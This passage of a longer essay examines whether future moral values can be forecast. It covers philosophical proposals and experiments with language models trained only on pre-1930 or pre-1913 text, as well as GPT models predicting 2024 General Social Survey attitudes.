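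His candidates are prisons, industrial meat production, the way societies put old people in institutions, and environmental damage. The argument about meat is especially old. *What will future generations condemn us for?* (2010), a blog post with the same title as Green's, quotes Appiah tracing it to Jeremy Bentham, who held in the eighteenth century that what matters is whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason.

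The first sign restricts the method to practices that already have critics. Green unintentionally gives an example of what this leaves out. He adds several candidates, such as the world's toleration of mass hunger alongside mass obesity, and then says that something about the treatment of mental illness probably belongs on the list too, though he can't quite say what. He may well be right, but until somebody does, his prediction is like that of the chess player who doesn't know which piece his brother moved.

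In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), the philosopher John Danaher proposes a more systematic approach. He uses the title term for the study of the values that future civilisations might hold and how those values might change. (Axiology is the theory of what is good and bad.) He describes a set of values by what it counts as good or bad, whose interests matter, how it ranks these things, and whether people should maximise them, protect them or treat them in some other way. On his account, values change when people add or drop a good, widen or narrow the circle of beings whose interests matter, or rank things differently. The causes may be intellectual, such as noticing an inconsistency, or material, such as a new technology. Danaher thinks it is probably no accident that the legal abolition of slavery followed the industrial revolution, when machines reduced the need for slave labour.

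He suggests exploring the possibilities by laying them out by dimension. A theory of equality, for instance, can put a high or low value on each of equal opportunity and equal outcomes, which gives four types. Past societies and living cultures offer evidence about which combinations can last and what brings them about.

Danaher accepts Popper's objections to predictive social science and does not claim to forecast. He wants to map the possibilities so that people can plan for several of them. He argues, against possible critics, that people can imagine values from outside their own moral outlook. Historians and anthropologists do it regularly, he says, and one can also push a current value to its extreme by imagining, for example, caring equally about all sentient life. That second method is additive in MacIntyre's sense, so a language model should be able to use it.

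### From a list of candidates to a winner

A list of possible future values is useful, but most minority ideas never become widely accepted. The best-known examples of Appiah's signs are practices that people did come to condemn. To know how well the signs predict condemnation, one would also have to count the practices that showed them and survived.

Some practices have shown signs on Appiah's list without ending up widely condemned. By 1900 campaigners had been attacking alcohol for most of a century. Drinkers tended to invoke custom and human nature, and many preferred not to think about what drunken men did to their families. Someone using the list could have predicted that later generations would condemn drinking, and might have felt vindicated when the United States banned alcohol nationally in 1920, but the ban ended in 1933. Moral criticism of lending at interest goes back even further,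 from Aristotle to the medieval Church, yet most people now see nothing wrong with a mortgage.

A good sign can still produce a poor forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 practices are under moral attack at some date and later generations will condemn 10 of them. The signs fit 9 of those 10, but also 38 of the other 190. A forecaster who relies on the signs would list 47 practices, of which later generations will condemn 9, or 19%. That is much better than the 5% expected from picking at random, but a government that banned everything on the list would ban 38 practices that later generations would not condemn. Historians could estimate the real figures with a backtest, by applying the signs to texts from, say, 1850 before looking up what happened next.

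They would also need to agree on which practices fit Appiah's criteria. Crisis Magazine's *What's Headed to History's Dustbin* finds that abortion fits them perfectly. Supporters of abortion rights would reply that they offer moral arguments about a woman's authority over her own body, and could accuse their opponents of ignoring what happens to women where abortion is illegal. The two sides of a dispute often disagree about whether a defender has a moral argument or only an excuse, so both can use the criteria to predict their own victory.

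Danaher's map has a similar problem because it contains so many possibilities. He names ten possible goods, including pleasure, knowledge, friendship, beauty, health and money. A society could rank ten goods from most to least important, without ties, in 3,628,800 ways, even before anyone decides whose pleasure or health counts. Danaher notes that people can picture only two or three dimensions at once and will probably need computers to explore the rest. A language model could describe life under hundreds of these rankings, but predicting which ones people will adopt requires knowing what makes values spread, which the map does not explain.

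Buhler (2023), in *Predicting what future people value*, is more optimistic. He thinks the problem of predicting future values is tractable and proposes looking for predictors of value change and studying past changes. These steps are sensible, but his optimism needs support from predictors that have passed a backtest. Lundgren (2023), in *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, argues for concentrating on disagreements and comparing systems of values, an approach that would also suit simulated interviews. If moral change often consists of a minority view gaining ground, several personas from 2050 who disagree are more informative than one who speaks for everybody.

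### Whether predicted values deserve deference

If somebody solved all these problems and could correctly predict what most people will value in 2050, there would be a serious case for deferring to the people of 2050. Earlier generations accepted slavery and denied women the vote, and it would be remarkable if the present generation were the first without comparable errors. People in 2050 will have more evidence, will have heard more arguments, and will have to live with what people decide now. Danaher mentions the hope of getting "ahead of the curve" morally, and notes that some American judges have reasoned from a wish to be on the right side of history. One proposal would align AI systems with forecast values instead of present ones.

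The obvious objection is that values can change for the worse. Danaher's example is the rise of fascism and nationalism, which narrowed the circle of people whose interests counted. An accurate forecast made in Germany in 1928 would have shown much wider support for Nazism ten years later, which would have been a reason to resist Nazism. Danaher accepts that people who think their present values are right may want a forecast to help protect those values. The same prediction can therefore support opposite policies, and it cannot settle which is better.

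The long-run record would look good even if values had changed at random, so defenders of deference can't rely on it alone to answer such disasters. Imagine that a coin toss moves a society's values one step left or right each decade, and that neither direction is better. The typical distance (the root mean square) between today's values and those of n decades ago is √n steps, which is about 3.2 steps for a century ago, 2.2 for fifty years ago and 1 for ten years ago. People who judge the past by their own values will therefore see their ancestors gradually approaching the truth. But the same formula applies to the future, so by today's standards the next century will typically end about 3.2 steps away from the truth.

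Moral opinion can change for good reasons. Abolitionists, for example, had good arguments, and they made people look at what happened on slave ships. But how much weight a new opinion deserves depends on why people changed their minds, and the mere fact that they did adds nothing. People who change their minds after learning new facts, or after hearing from those whom a practice harms, are better guides than people who change them because a government has closed the newspapers. So to know whether predicted values deserve deference, we need to predict the causes of those values as well as the values themselves.

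Once we know those causes, the forecast is often unnecessary. If people in 2050 will reject factory farming because of Bentham's argument about suffering, anyone can assess that argument now. Deferring to future people makes a difference only when they will have reasons that nobody can yet state. According to Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments, those reasons are also the hardest to predict.

### Approval produced by the choice itself

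Another problem would remain even if the forecast were perfect and nobody had manipulated anyone. Today's choices help determine who will exist to judge them, and people tend to approve of what they grew up with.

Take a government that can leave a valley as it is (policy A) or flood it for a reservoir (policy B). Under A, children grow up among farms and old villages. Under B, they grow up beside a lake and learn to sail. Suppose that a perfect forecast gives these results, with everyone preferring one policy or the other:

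| Who is asked in 2050 | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| People who grew up under A | 80% | 20% |
| People who grew up under B | 20% | 80% |

The first population favours policy A and the second favours policy B to the same degree, so averaging their views gives an even split. The forecast therefore doesn't rank the policies, even though it is perfect.

A single forecast of opinion in 2050 conceals this. Let p be the forecaster's probability that the government will choose A. The expected support for A in 2050 is

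0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p,

which is above one half whenever p is above one half. If the forecaster thinks A is 70% likely, the forecast shows 62% support for it. A minister might take this as a reason to choose A, but the majority exists only because the forecaster already expected that choice. A persona prompt can have the same effect without any numbers. If the scenario mentions a lake, the simulated resident has grown up beside it.

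Unequal results would not necessarily show which policy is better. If 90% of the people under A approved of A and only 60% of those under B approved of B, A might be the better policy, or it might only be better at making people like it. To see why these explanations are hard to separate, suppose growing up under a policy makes some share of people approve of it, whatever its merits, and the rest judge without that influence. If s is that share, which can differ between the two policies, and m is the proportion of the rest who prefer A, then approval of A among those who grew up under A is s + (1 − s)m, and approval of B among those who grew up under B is s + (1 − s)(1 − m).

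The 80% figures would result if each policy won over 60% of its population and the rest divided evenly. They would also result if A won over 50% of its population, B won over 67% of its own, and the rest in both populations preferred A by 60 to 40. The second case gives some reason to favor A, but surveying either population, or both, could not distinguish it from the first.

### Ways to rank the policies anyway

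The most promising reply is to ask about needs that both populations share. People who disagree about the valley still agree that unsafe drinking water is bad. If 6% of households would lack safe water under A and 1% under B, B is better on this point whichever population one consults. Popper offers some support for this approach because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he wanted governments to deal with generally acknowledged misery and leave the pursuit of happiness to individuals. Danaher cites a theory that all moral systems address the same seven basic problems of cooperation, which would give different populations some common ground even where their solutions differ.

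However, shared needs produce a clear ranking only if one policy meets every need at least as well as the alternatives do. If the reservoir supplies safe water but forces 400 families from their homes, both populations may recognise the benefit and the harm but weigh them differently. Those who grew up by the reservoir may think the water was easily worth it, in which case their upbringing has again helped to decide the answer.

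Another possibility is to ask people who have known both ways of life. John Stuart Mill similarly recommended comparing two pleasures by trusting people who have experienced both. Researchers could interview real people today, such as residents of an existing reservoir town who remember the valley, about what they lost and gained. Their answers would be imperfect evidence, because they all knew the valley first and those who hated the change may have left, but they could help show how much of the approval is due to habit.

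The government could also favour the choice that is easier to undo. A later generation can still flood a valley that was left alone, but it cannot bring back the villages by draining a reservoir. This favours A without any prediction of what people will think, and it is consistent with Popper's preference for changing one thing at a time so that people can notice and correct mistakes. But if the nearby town is short of water now, waiting will harm its residents.

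If planners still want to use simulated people, they should interview at least one who grew up under each policy and ask them all the same questions. If each approves of the policy they grew up under, planners should not count those approvals as votes. Their reasons could still be useful, especially if the person from the lakeside mentions a harm from the reservoir that its designers overlooked, because engineers can check that claim today.

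## A language model trained on text up to 1930 and asked about later times

Researchers can test the kind of interview that Lefevre gave by repeating it from an earlier date. They can take a historically bounded model, meaning one trained only on text published up to a chosen date. If that date is 1930, they can ask the model about 1970 or 2026 and compare its answers with what happened. A modern model playing someone from 1930 is unsuitable because its training data covers the decades that followed. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight, just as a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that came after it.

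### How researchers built talkie

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present the largest such model they knew of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers stopped at the end of 1930 because American copyright had expired on everything published up to then.

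Old text is hard to learn from, partly because every page has to be transcribed from paper. In the developers' experiments, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. To look for other effects of using old text, the developers also trained a model on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of computing as talkie. Talkie did about as well as this model on basic language understanding and arithmetic but worse on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

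After this training, a model only continues text. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, the developers trained it further on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its replies, and the average grade for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They admit that using a modern judge inevitably makes the model's behaviour less true to its period; an earlier version, for example, wrote listicles after this stage.

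For a test of values, opinions matter more than style. A judge from 2026 may score the more modern of two replies higher even when it is only supposed to grade how well they follow instructions. The developers also released a version of talkie from before its conversational training, which is safer to ask about morals.

### Its answers about 2026 and a second world war

According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie was asked about 2026 and described a Europe with a billion inhabitants, iron railways and penny novels. It also described steamships that connected London and New York in ten days. Europe actually has about 750 million people, and nearly everyone who travels from London to New York flies there in about eight hours.

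The ten-day crossing was already out of date in 1930, since the German liner *Bremen* had crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929. A persistence forecast made in 1930, which assumes no further progress in ships, would therefore have been closer to the truth than talkie's answer. Talkie's answer about sound films was also out of date. It called them overrated and predicted that they would never replace silent films, although Hollywood had almost stopped making silent films by the end of 1930.

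The likely reason is that 1930 is only the latest date in talkie's training text, as Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out, and much of that text is far older. In Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, Duvenaud explains that talkie also receives no standing instructions, so nothing tells it which year to treat as the present, and that as far as the developers can tell, it is not capable enough to work out its own cutoff. Daryani and colleagues found a milder lag in recent commercial models, whose undated answers fitted surveys from several years before the latest one. A persona from 2050 may therefore start from opinions that are already old.

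When asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It also warned of smouldering hatreds in Europe, possible clashes between China and Japan or between Italy and Yugoslavia, and a spark that might start a fire at any moment. The warning about China and Japan looks good in hindsight, since Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931. But the answer as a whole is impossible to score, because it rules out a war and also warns that one could start at any moment. Both opinions were familiar at the time. Many governments had signed a pact renouncing war in 1928, but plenty of writers still expected another war.

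In a different user's session, which Landymore describes, talkie predicted a world war in 1936 and also predicted that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999. A single quoted answer can make the model look either prescient or blind, depending on which answer is chosen. To get a forecast from talkie, researchers would have to ask the question hundreds of times and count the answers, or read the probability that the model gives to "yes".

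Missing concepts can also cause failures that are harder to notice. In an exchange that a user posted online, talkie interpreted "digital computers" as people who count on their fingers. This is a single anecdote, but the misreading is reasonable, since in 1930 a computer was usually a person employed to do calculations, and a digit is a finger. Popper's unforeseen ideas can therefore spoil an interview without stopping it. Someone who asked whether digital computers should decide who gets a bank loan could receive a fluent answer about clerks. We notice the mistake because we know what the words came to mean. Someone interviewing a persona from 2050 would not notice a similar mistake, because the questioner and the model both belong to the 2020s.

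### How surprising later events were to it

For a more systematic test, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured how surprising each one was to talkie. Average surprise increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

Surprise here has an exact meaning. As the model reads a description, it gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives a probability p for the whole description. If the description is B bytes long (an English letter takes up one byte), then

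bits per byte = −log₂ p / B.

Dividing by the length makes long and short descriptions comparable. The less probable the model finds the text, the higher the number.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to several bounded models, including their own TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They used 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. Where a model has a version without conversational training, the figures below are for that version.

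| Model | Last year of training text | Bits per byte, events before the cutoff | Bits per byte, events after the cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.671 | 2.254 | 1.35 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |

For a 60-letter description, talkie averages about 68 bits before the cutoff and 96 bits after it. The 28-bit difference makes the later description about 270 million times less probable. Spread over ten words, this is only a factor of about seven per word.

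Descriptions of later events might be harder to predict, so a modern model makes a useful comparison. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has a 2023 cutoff, surprise was roughly constant across the decades and fell slightly for recent ones. Its ratio is 1.42, as high as talkie's, but that figure is unreliable because only 38 of the events happened after its cutoff.

The rise in surprise is good evidence that the bounded models lack most later knowledge, but much weaker evidence about their foresight, because surprise also rises with new names and new words. A model might give a very low probability to the name "Lee Harvey Oswald" even if it predicts that an American president will be shot one day. The levelling off after the 1960s probably reflects how little foresight talkie had left by then, and doesn't mean that it predicts 2005 as well as 1965. Surprise also doesn't measure values, since a low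 probability for a sentence about legal abortion doesn't show what moral judgement of abortion the model would produce.

A controlled experiment with classical Chinese text shows that the measure responds to later text in the training data. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on books selected as older than 1840 and tested it on a chronicle of the years 1645 to 1911 that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. Relative to a modern model, its surprise was 1.33 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. Liu then trained a second model on the same text plus later court records and some later books, which enlarged the training text by only 2.7%. The second model's ratio was 1.16, and the two models' results began to differ in the 1820s, when the added records begin.

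The court records in the original training text stopped in 1820, so the first model knew less about the last twenty years before its official cutoff. Liu concludes that the test measures how well a model's sources cover a period and cannot establish a single cutoff year. Similarly, most of TypewriterLM's text comes from the nineteenth century, although its cutoff is 1913. On some subjects, a "1930 model" may have knowledge only from 1900 or earlier, which would also explain the slow steamships.

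### Leakage from after the cutoff

The opposite problem is leakage, when information from after the cutoff gets into the training text. Someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936 and which important laws he signed. It named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who won his first presidential election in 1932, and listed laws from 1933 and 1935. The model could not have extrapolated the names and dates of those laws from text up to 1930. Levine and colleagues' filter for anachronistic documents had missed some. They report that the 13-billion-parameter model's output also includes a few details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

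If talkie had predicted a second world war, it might have been drawing on text from after 1930 that had leaked into its training data. Such leakage usually makes a backtest look better than it should, and researchers can't correct for it unless they find it.

Text written after the cutoff can get into the training data when a library has recorded the wrong date for a book or when an old novel carries a modern introduction. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to serials that their library data had dated by the year the series began. An early version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because every volume of the journal of the House of Representatives had been dated to 1789, when the journal began.

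They also tested recall directly by asking each model about 1,744 events. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and some correct further detail for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, but almost never for later events. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, its answers showed knowledge of 0.9% of the later events, or about nine out of 1,025. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that fails on two-thirds of the events within its own period could also have been trained on text about many later ones without its answers showing it. Liu's searches of the Chinese training text found at least four books that appear to be too late and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor, none of which the tests on the model would have revealed.

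Leaked values are even harder to find, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a novel from 1890 comes with a 1958 preface that praises the author for being ahead of her time on women's work. If the preface mentions no events after 1930, a test of historical facts would miss it. But a few thousand prefaces like it would teach a model which side of the argument won, which is what the model is supposed to predict in a backtest of moral opinion.

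### The missing test against later surveys

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a bounded model plays people of a later date and its answers are scored against surveys from that date. The closest is a small check in the appendix of *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). In it, talkie completed sentences judging contested practices, including contraception, the death penalty and paid work for married women. Eight of the sentences came from Gallup polls first held between the mid-1930s and 1969. Talkie's usual verdict on five of the eight matched the majority in the oldest available poll.

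Tossing a coin for each sentence would do at least that well about 36% of the time. The model also answered for itself, without being told to answer as a person of 1936 or 1969. Yakura and colleagues treat the result as evidence about the model's voice, not as a test against the opinion of the model's own era, for which no polls exist.

A proper test could start from the same polls. Researchers would ask the model what share of Americans would approve of each practice in 1936 and in 1970, and also ask without giving a date. With a version that only continues text, they could write the opening of a newspaper report on a poll and let the model supply the percentage. The undated question matters because a 1930 model may treat the date 1970 as a sign of fiction, as Hubinger and colleagues suspected of GPT-3.5. Its training text probably includes many novels about the future, such as those by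 H. G. Wells.

The score should compare the model with a persistence forecast that repeats the 1936 result. One simple version is

skill = 1 − (sum of the model's errors) / (sum of the persistence forecast's errors),

which is above zero only if the model does better. Here is an example with invented percentages.

| Practice | Approve, 1936 survey | Approve, 1970 survey | Model's answer for 1970 |
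|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work for married women | 20 | 60 | 35 |
| The death penalty | 60 | 50 | 65 |
| Contraception | 70 | 80 | 60 |

The persistence forecast is wrong by 40, 10 and 10 points, or 60 in total. The model is wrong by 25, 15 and 20 points, also 60 in total, so its skill is zero. It correctly predicted that approval of working wives would rise, but a planner would have done just as well overall with the old survey.

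The 1936 questions also provide a baseline. Talkie's training text came from people who wrote for publication, while polls sample the general public, so some of its errors would have nothing to do with the passage of time. Its errors for 1936, only six years after the cutoff, would come largely from this mismatch. The increase in error between 1936 and 1970 would therefore be a better estimate of how much error the extra 34 years added.

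If talkie estimated 1970 opinion badly, opinion in 1970 might have been unpredictable from 1930, or the model might be too weak to estimate opinion at all. Talkie's modern twin, which was trained on text about 1970, helps distinguish these explanations. If the twin also did badly, the cause would be the weakness of the models, and talkie's failure would not be evidence about predictability.

Researchers would also have to choose the questions without looking at how opinion changed. Yakura and colleagues wanted a striking contrast for a different purpose, so they reasonably picked topics on which the two eras differ. They took the rest of their sentences from the General Social Survey, starting with the questions in each category where opinion had changed most. In a backtest, choosing questions this way would inflate the score of any model that always predicts a large change.

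Ranke-4B, a family of models by Göttlich and colleagues, would allow a stronger test because it has separate versions with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Regular polling began in the mid-1930s, so researchers could give the 1939 and 1946 versions real survey results from before their cutoffs and have them predict later ones. They could also ask all five versions about 1950. If the forecasts did not improve with later cutoffs, the models would probably be repeating a general idea of progress. Göttlich and colleagues hope to extend measures of attitudes to times before surveys existed, which requires the models to be right about their own period but not to predict later ones.

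Even a good result would cover only a small piece of history. Approval of working wives, contraception and divorce rose together in many countries, so fifty successful predictions about such topics might amount to one successful prediction that society would become more liberal. Using five models with training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946 would add less evidence than their number suggests, because all five would be predicting the same post-war decades.

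### Telling a modern model that it is 1914

The test can also be reversed, using a modern model and a past date. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue them in the same style. The prompt stated the date and included either one example or twenty. The researchers then dated the continuations with a smaller model they had trained to guess when a text was published.

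Most of the continuations looked like twenty-first-century prose. The researchers compared their apparent dates with those of genuine passages using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006, although its writing made less sense.

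Further training worked much better than prompting. After the researchers trained GPT-4o mini on about two thousand passages from the period, its divergence fell to 0.002, but human experts could still often identify the genuine passages. A second experiment used topics that people now understand differently, such as sunrise on the Moon, which a writer in 1913 imagined in rich colours because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without air. The experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question and had to find the genuine one. They chose the genuine passage 56% of the time, a further-trained GPT-4o mini's answer 30%, ordinary GPT-4o's 10% and ordinary GPT-4o mini's 4%. Random choice would have given each 25%.

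*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 866 questions from texts published between 1831 and 1930. Comparing talkie with its twin on this benchmark separates the effect of the training text from that of size. Talkie picked the missing words of a period passage from several options correctly 39.5% of the time, and the twin did so 18.2% of the time. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie scored 44.0% and the twin 34.1%. When models had to write their own answers, the large commercial models beat the bounded ones, though no model was fully convincing.

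A model that cannot write in the style of 1914, despite the many books from that time available to learn from, may have no hope of writing in the style of 2050, but planners do not need its slang. GPT-4o might accurately describe what people in 1914 thought about divorce while writing like a modern encyclopedia. The survey comparisons by Daryani and colleagues are better evidence about opinions, and in them the models' answers shifted in roughly the right direction, but not far enough.

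GPT-4o failed because the examples of the right style in its prompt were too weak to override the patterns it had learned from modern text. Those patterns will also affect a persona from 2050.

The remedy is not available for the future, because nobody has any genuine passages from 2050. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens could train a model on genuine passages from 1914, and researchers who tune modern models on the text of successive centuries also depend on having genuine text from each century.

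### What talking to a 1930 model does to people

Yakura and colleagues also tested whether talking to talkie changes people's view of the past. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their plan beforehand. They randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States or Britain to either talkie (121 people) or GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model (119 people). Participants chatted with their model and played a game in which they predicted how it would judge certain practices and why. A typical session took 22 minutes.

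Before and after their conversations, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good, both today and about 100 years ago. People tend to believe that morality has declined, and both groups initially rated people of 100 years ago higher than people today. After talking to talkie, participants lowered their rating of people 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66. In the GPT-5.5 group, that rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group. Talkie reduced the perceived decline by 0.79 points more than GPT-5.5 did (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15).

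Participants who had talked to talkie were also more likely to report seeing the world from a new perspective, but there was no clear difference in how much they reconsidered their own values. One wrote that the experience "made me wonder what we believe now that future generations will find shocking". Planners hope a persona from 2050 will have a similar effect.

The experiment does not show that the 1930 cutoff alone caused the effect. Participants knew they were talking to a historical model, and talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in size, style and training data. Yakura and colleagues suggest using talkie's modern twin for a closer comparison. They measured the effect only minutes after the conversation, so it may not last. The choice of topics probably contributed to the effect too, because the two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve practices in the pool. Many participants asked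 talkie about women, race and homosexuality, and a harsh answer about interracial marriage could easily lower someone's opinion of how kind people used to be.

Yakura and colleagues state that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the time believed. The model extends a written record that over-represents people with the education to write and the connections to get published. The participants nevertheless changed their opinion of the real people of a century ago. Opinion polling began only in the 1930s, so no survey can show whether their new ratings are more accurate.

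The size of the effect is encouraging for anyone who wants to use simulated future people to make planners think. It is also a reason for caution, because the effect didn't depend on anyone showing that the model was accurate. Historians can compare talkie's answers with letters and diaries from 1930, but no such records exist yet for checking simulated people from 2050.

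## Forecasting American attitudes for 2024

Modern models and recent surveys allow a shorter version of the polling test proposed for a 1930 model. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) gave two OpenAI models past results from an American survey and compared their predictions for 2024 with the survey's actual results. In the first test, most of GPT-3.5's predictions stayed close to 2010 opinion. In the second, GPT-4o predicted the continuation of a trend that had already stopped.

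Developers mostly train AI systems to suit the preferences of people alive now. Ghenis, of the policy-modelling organisation PolicyEngine, proposes using forecasts of later values as part of the target. The size and direction of the forecasting errors therefore matter for AI training as well as for opinion research.

### The survey and the prompt

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey since 1972. It rarely changes the wording of a question, to keep answers from different decades comparable. According to NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025), it collected the 2024 answers between April and December 2024. For each question, Ghenis calculated the percentage of people who gave the answer he classed as liberal, excluding those who said they didn't know.

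He gave the model a question's past percentages by year and asked for one number. For same-sex relations, GPT-4o received the share of Americans who call them "not wrong at all": 11% in 1973, 13% in 1990, 29% in 2000, 42% in 2010, 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. He told the model that it was a social scientist in 2021 and asked for the percentage in 2024.

Ghenis describes four methods to compare with the models: the persistence forecast, a straight line fitted through the past results, and two standard statistical methods that give more weight to recent changes. He scores a forecast by its mean absolute error, the average distance in percentage points between prediction and result.

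### Sixteen questions from 2010 to 2024

In the first test, GPT-3.5 received data up to 2010 and predicted the results for 2024. Its mean error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for persistence. Its skill score was about 0.30 by the formula used earlier for the 1930 model, where zero means no better than persistence. The table shows how far each prediction and actual opinion moved from the 2010 figure.

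| Answer | 2010 | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of the ban on school prayer | 44% | +2 | +2 |
| Reject the claim that women are unsuited to politics | 79% | +2 | +3 |
| Too little spending on education | 72% | +3 | +4 |
| Favour gun permits | 74% | −2 | −4 |
| Call themselves liberal | 29% | +2 | 0 |
| Too little spending on the environment | 57% | +3 | +9 |
| Too little spending on health | 60% | +20 | +14 |
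| Other people can be trusted | 33% | −2 | −8 |
| Other people try to be fair | 38% | +2 | +8 |
| Marijuana should be legal | 48% | +12 | +20 |
| Premarital sex is not wrong | 53% | +3 | +12 |
| Government should reduce inequality | 42% | +3 | +12 |
| Government should help the poor | 28% | +2 | +11 |
| Oppose the death penalty | 32% | −2 | +8 |
| Allow abortion for any reason | 44% | +2 | +16 |
| Too little spending on race issues | 34% | +3 | +17 |

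Added up regardless of direction, the predicted changes in opinion totaled 65 points and the actual changes totaled 148, so the model predicted 44% as much movement as occurred. This is just below the 45 to 68% that Daryani and colleagues found when they asked models about countries with clear trends.

Even the 44% makes the forecast look better than it was, because health and marijuana account for 32 of the 65 points. The model moved each of the other 14 answers by two or three points, whether actual opinion stayed the same or changed by 17. These predictions nearly repeat the 2010 figures, with a small shift in a plausible direction.

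The model usually predicted the direction of change correctly. The preprint's text reports 15 correct out of 16, but its table marks two as wrong: opposition to the death penalty and the share of people who call themselves liberal. The share of liberals did not change in the rounded figures, which may explain the discrepancy. Getting directions right was not difficult, because 13 of the 16 answers became more common, and someone who predicted a liberal shift on every question would have got those 13 right. The model improved on that guess by correctly predicting declines in trust and in support for gun permits, but did worse on opposition to the death penalty.

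Ghenis also calls this a 14-year forecast, which is misleading because GPT-3.5's training text ran to September 2021. That text could have covered many of the intervening changes, including the legalisation of marijuana in a series of states from 2012 onwards. Ghenis lists contamination as a possible problem.

The model does not seem to have used later survey figures much, though. For five of the questions (premarital sex, race spending, abortion, gun permits and the death penalty), Ghenis also gives results for 2018, which were public well before the cutoff. A planner in 2021 who used those results as the forecast for 2024 would have had a mean error of 4.6 points, compared with the model's 9.8. The model predicted that 37% would want more spending on race issues, although 56% already did in 2018. It may not have learned the later figures, or it may have followed the prompt and reasoned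 from 2010.

The choice of questions may have helped the model too. Ghenis did not register his plan in advance, and he says he tested only questions on which opinion had changed in the past. Persistence is a weaker baseline on such questions than on stable ones. His list also includes a seventeenth question, which is missing from this table and is the subject of the second test.

### The reversal on same-sex relations

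GPT-4o's training text ended in October 2023, so the 2024 results were still in the future. It predicted that 69% of Americans would say same-sex relations were not wrong at all, with a 90% confidence interval of 66 to 72%. The survey found 54.7%, so the prediction was 14.3 points too high. Assuming no change from the earlier figure of 62% would have missed by 7.3 points, about half as much.

GPT-4o predicted that acceptance would grow faster than it ever had in the figures the model received. Its forecast, a rise from 62% to 69% in three years, required growth of 2.3 points a year, while the fastest earlier growth was about 1.9 points a year, between 2010 and 2018. A straight line fitted to the same six figures gives about 61% for 2024, which would have been closer to the actual result than either the persistence forecast or GPT-4o's.

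There were signs before the model's cutoff that acceptance might be falling. The survey's 2022 result, released in May 2023, was 61%, but the prompt stopped at 2021. In Gallup's polling, the share of Americans who called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023. Ghenis kept the test simple by telling GPT-4o that it was 2021, but this may have made the model less likely to draw on its training data about 2022 and 2023.

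The fall appeared in every group he examined.

| Group | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 76% | 71% | −5 |
| Independents | 59% | 57% | −2 |
| Republicans | 43% | 36% | −7 |
| Aged 18–29 | 79% | 69% | −10 |
| Aged 30–44 | 68% | 61% | −7 |
| Aged 45–64 | 61% | 51% | −10 |
| Aged 65 and over | 53% | 45% | −8 |

Ghenis considers the larger fall among Republicans consistent with a political backlash. The age figures count against the simpler theory that acceptance must keep growing because tolerant young people replace their elders. Young people were still the most accepting age group in 2024, but their acceptance had dropped as sharply as that of any other age group.

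Acceptance fell slightly more among all respondents than within any one party. That suggests the sample also contained fewer Democrats or more Republicans in 2024, either because people had switched parties or because different people responded.

### How much the survey method explains

NORC traditionally interviewed people face to face. Because of the pandemic, it conducted the 2021 survey online, with some telephone interviews. Ghenis suggests that part of the fall by 2024 may be due to the change of method, since people may answer sensitive questions more frankly when no interviewer is present.

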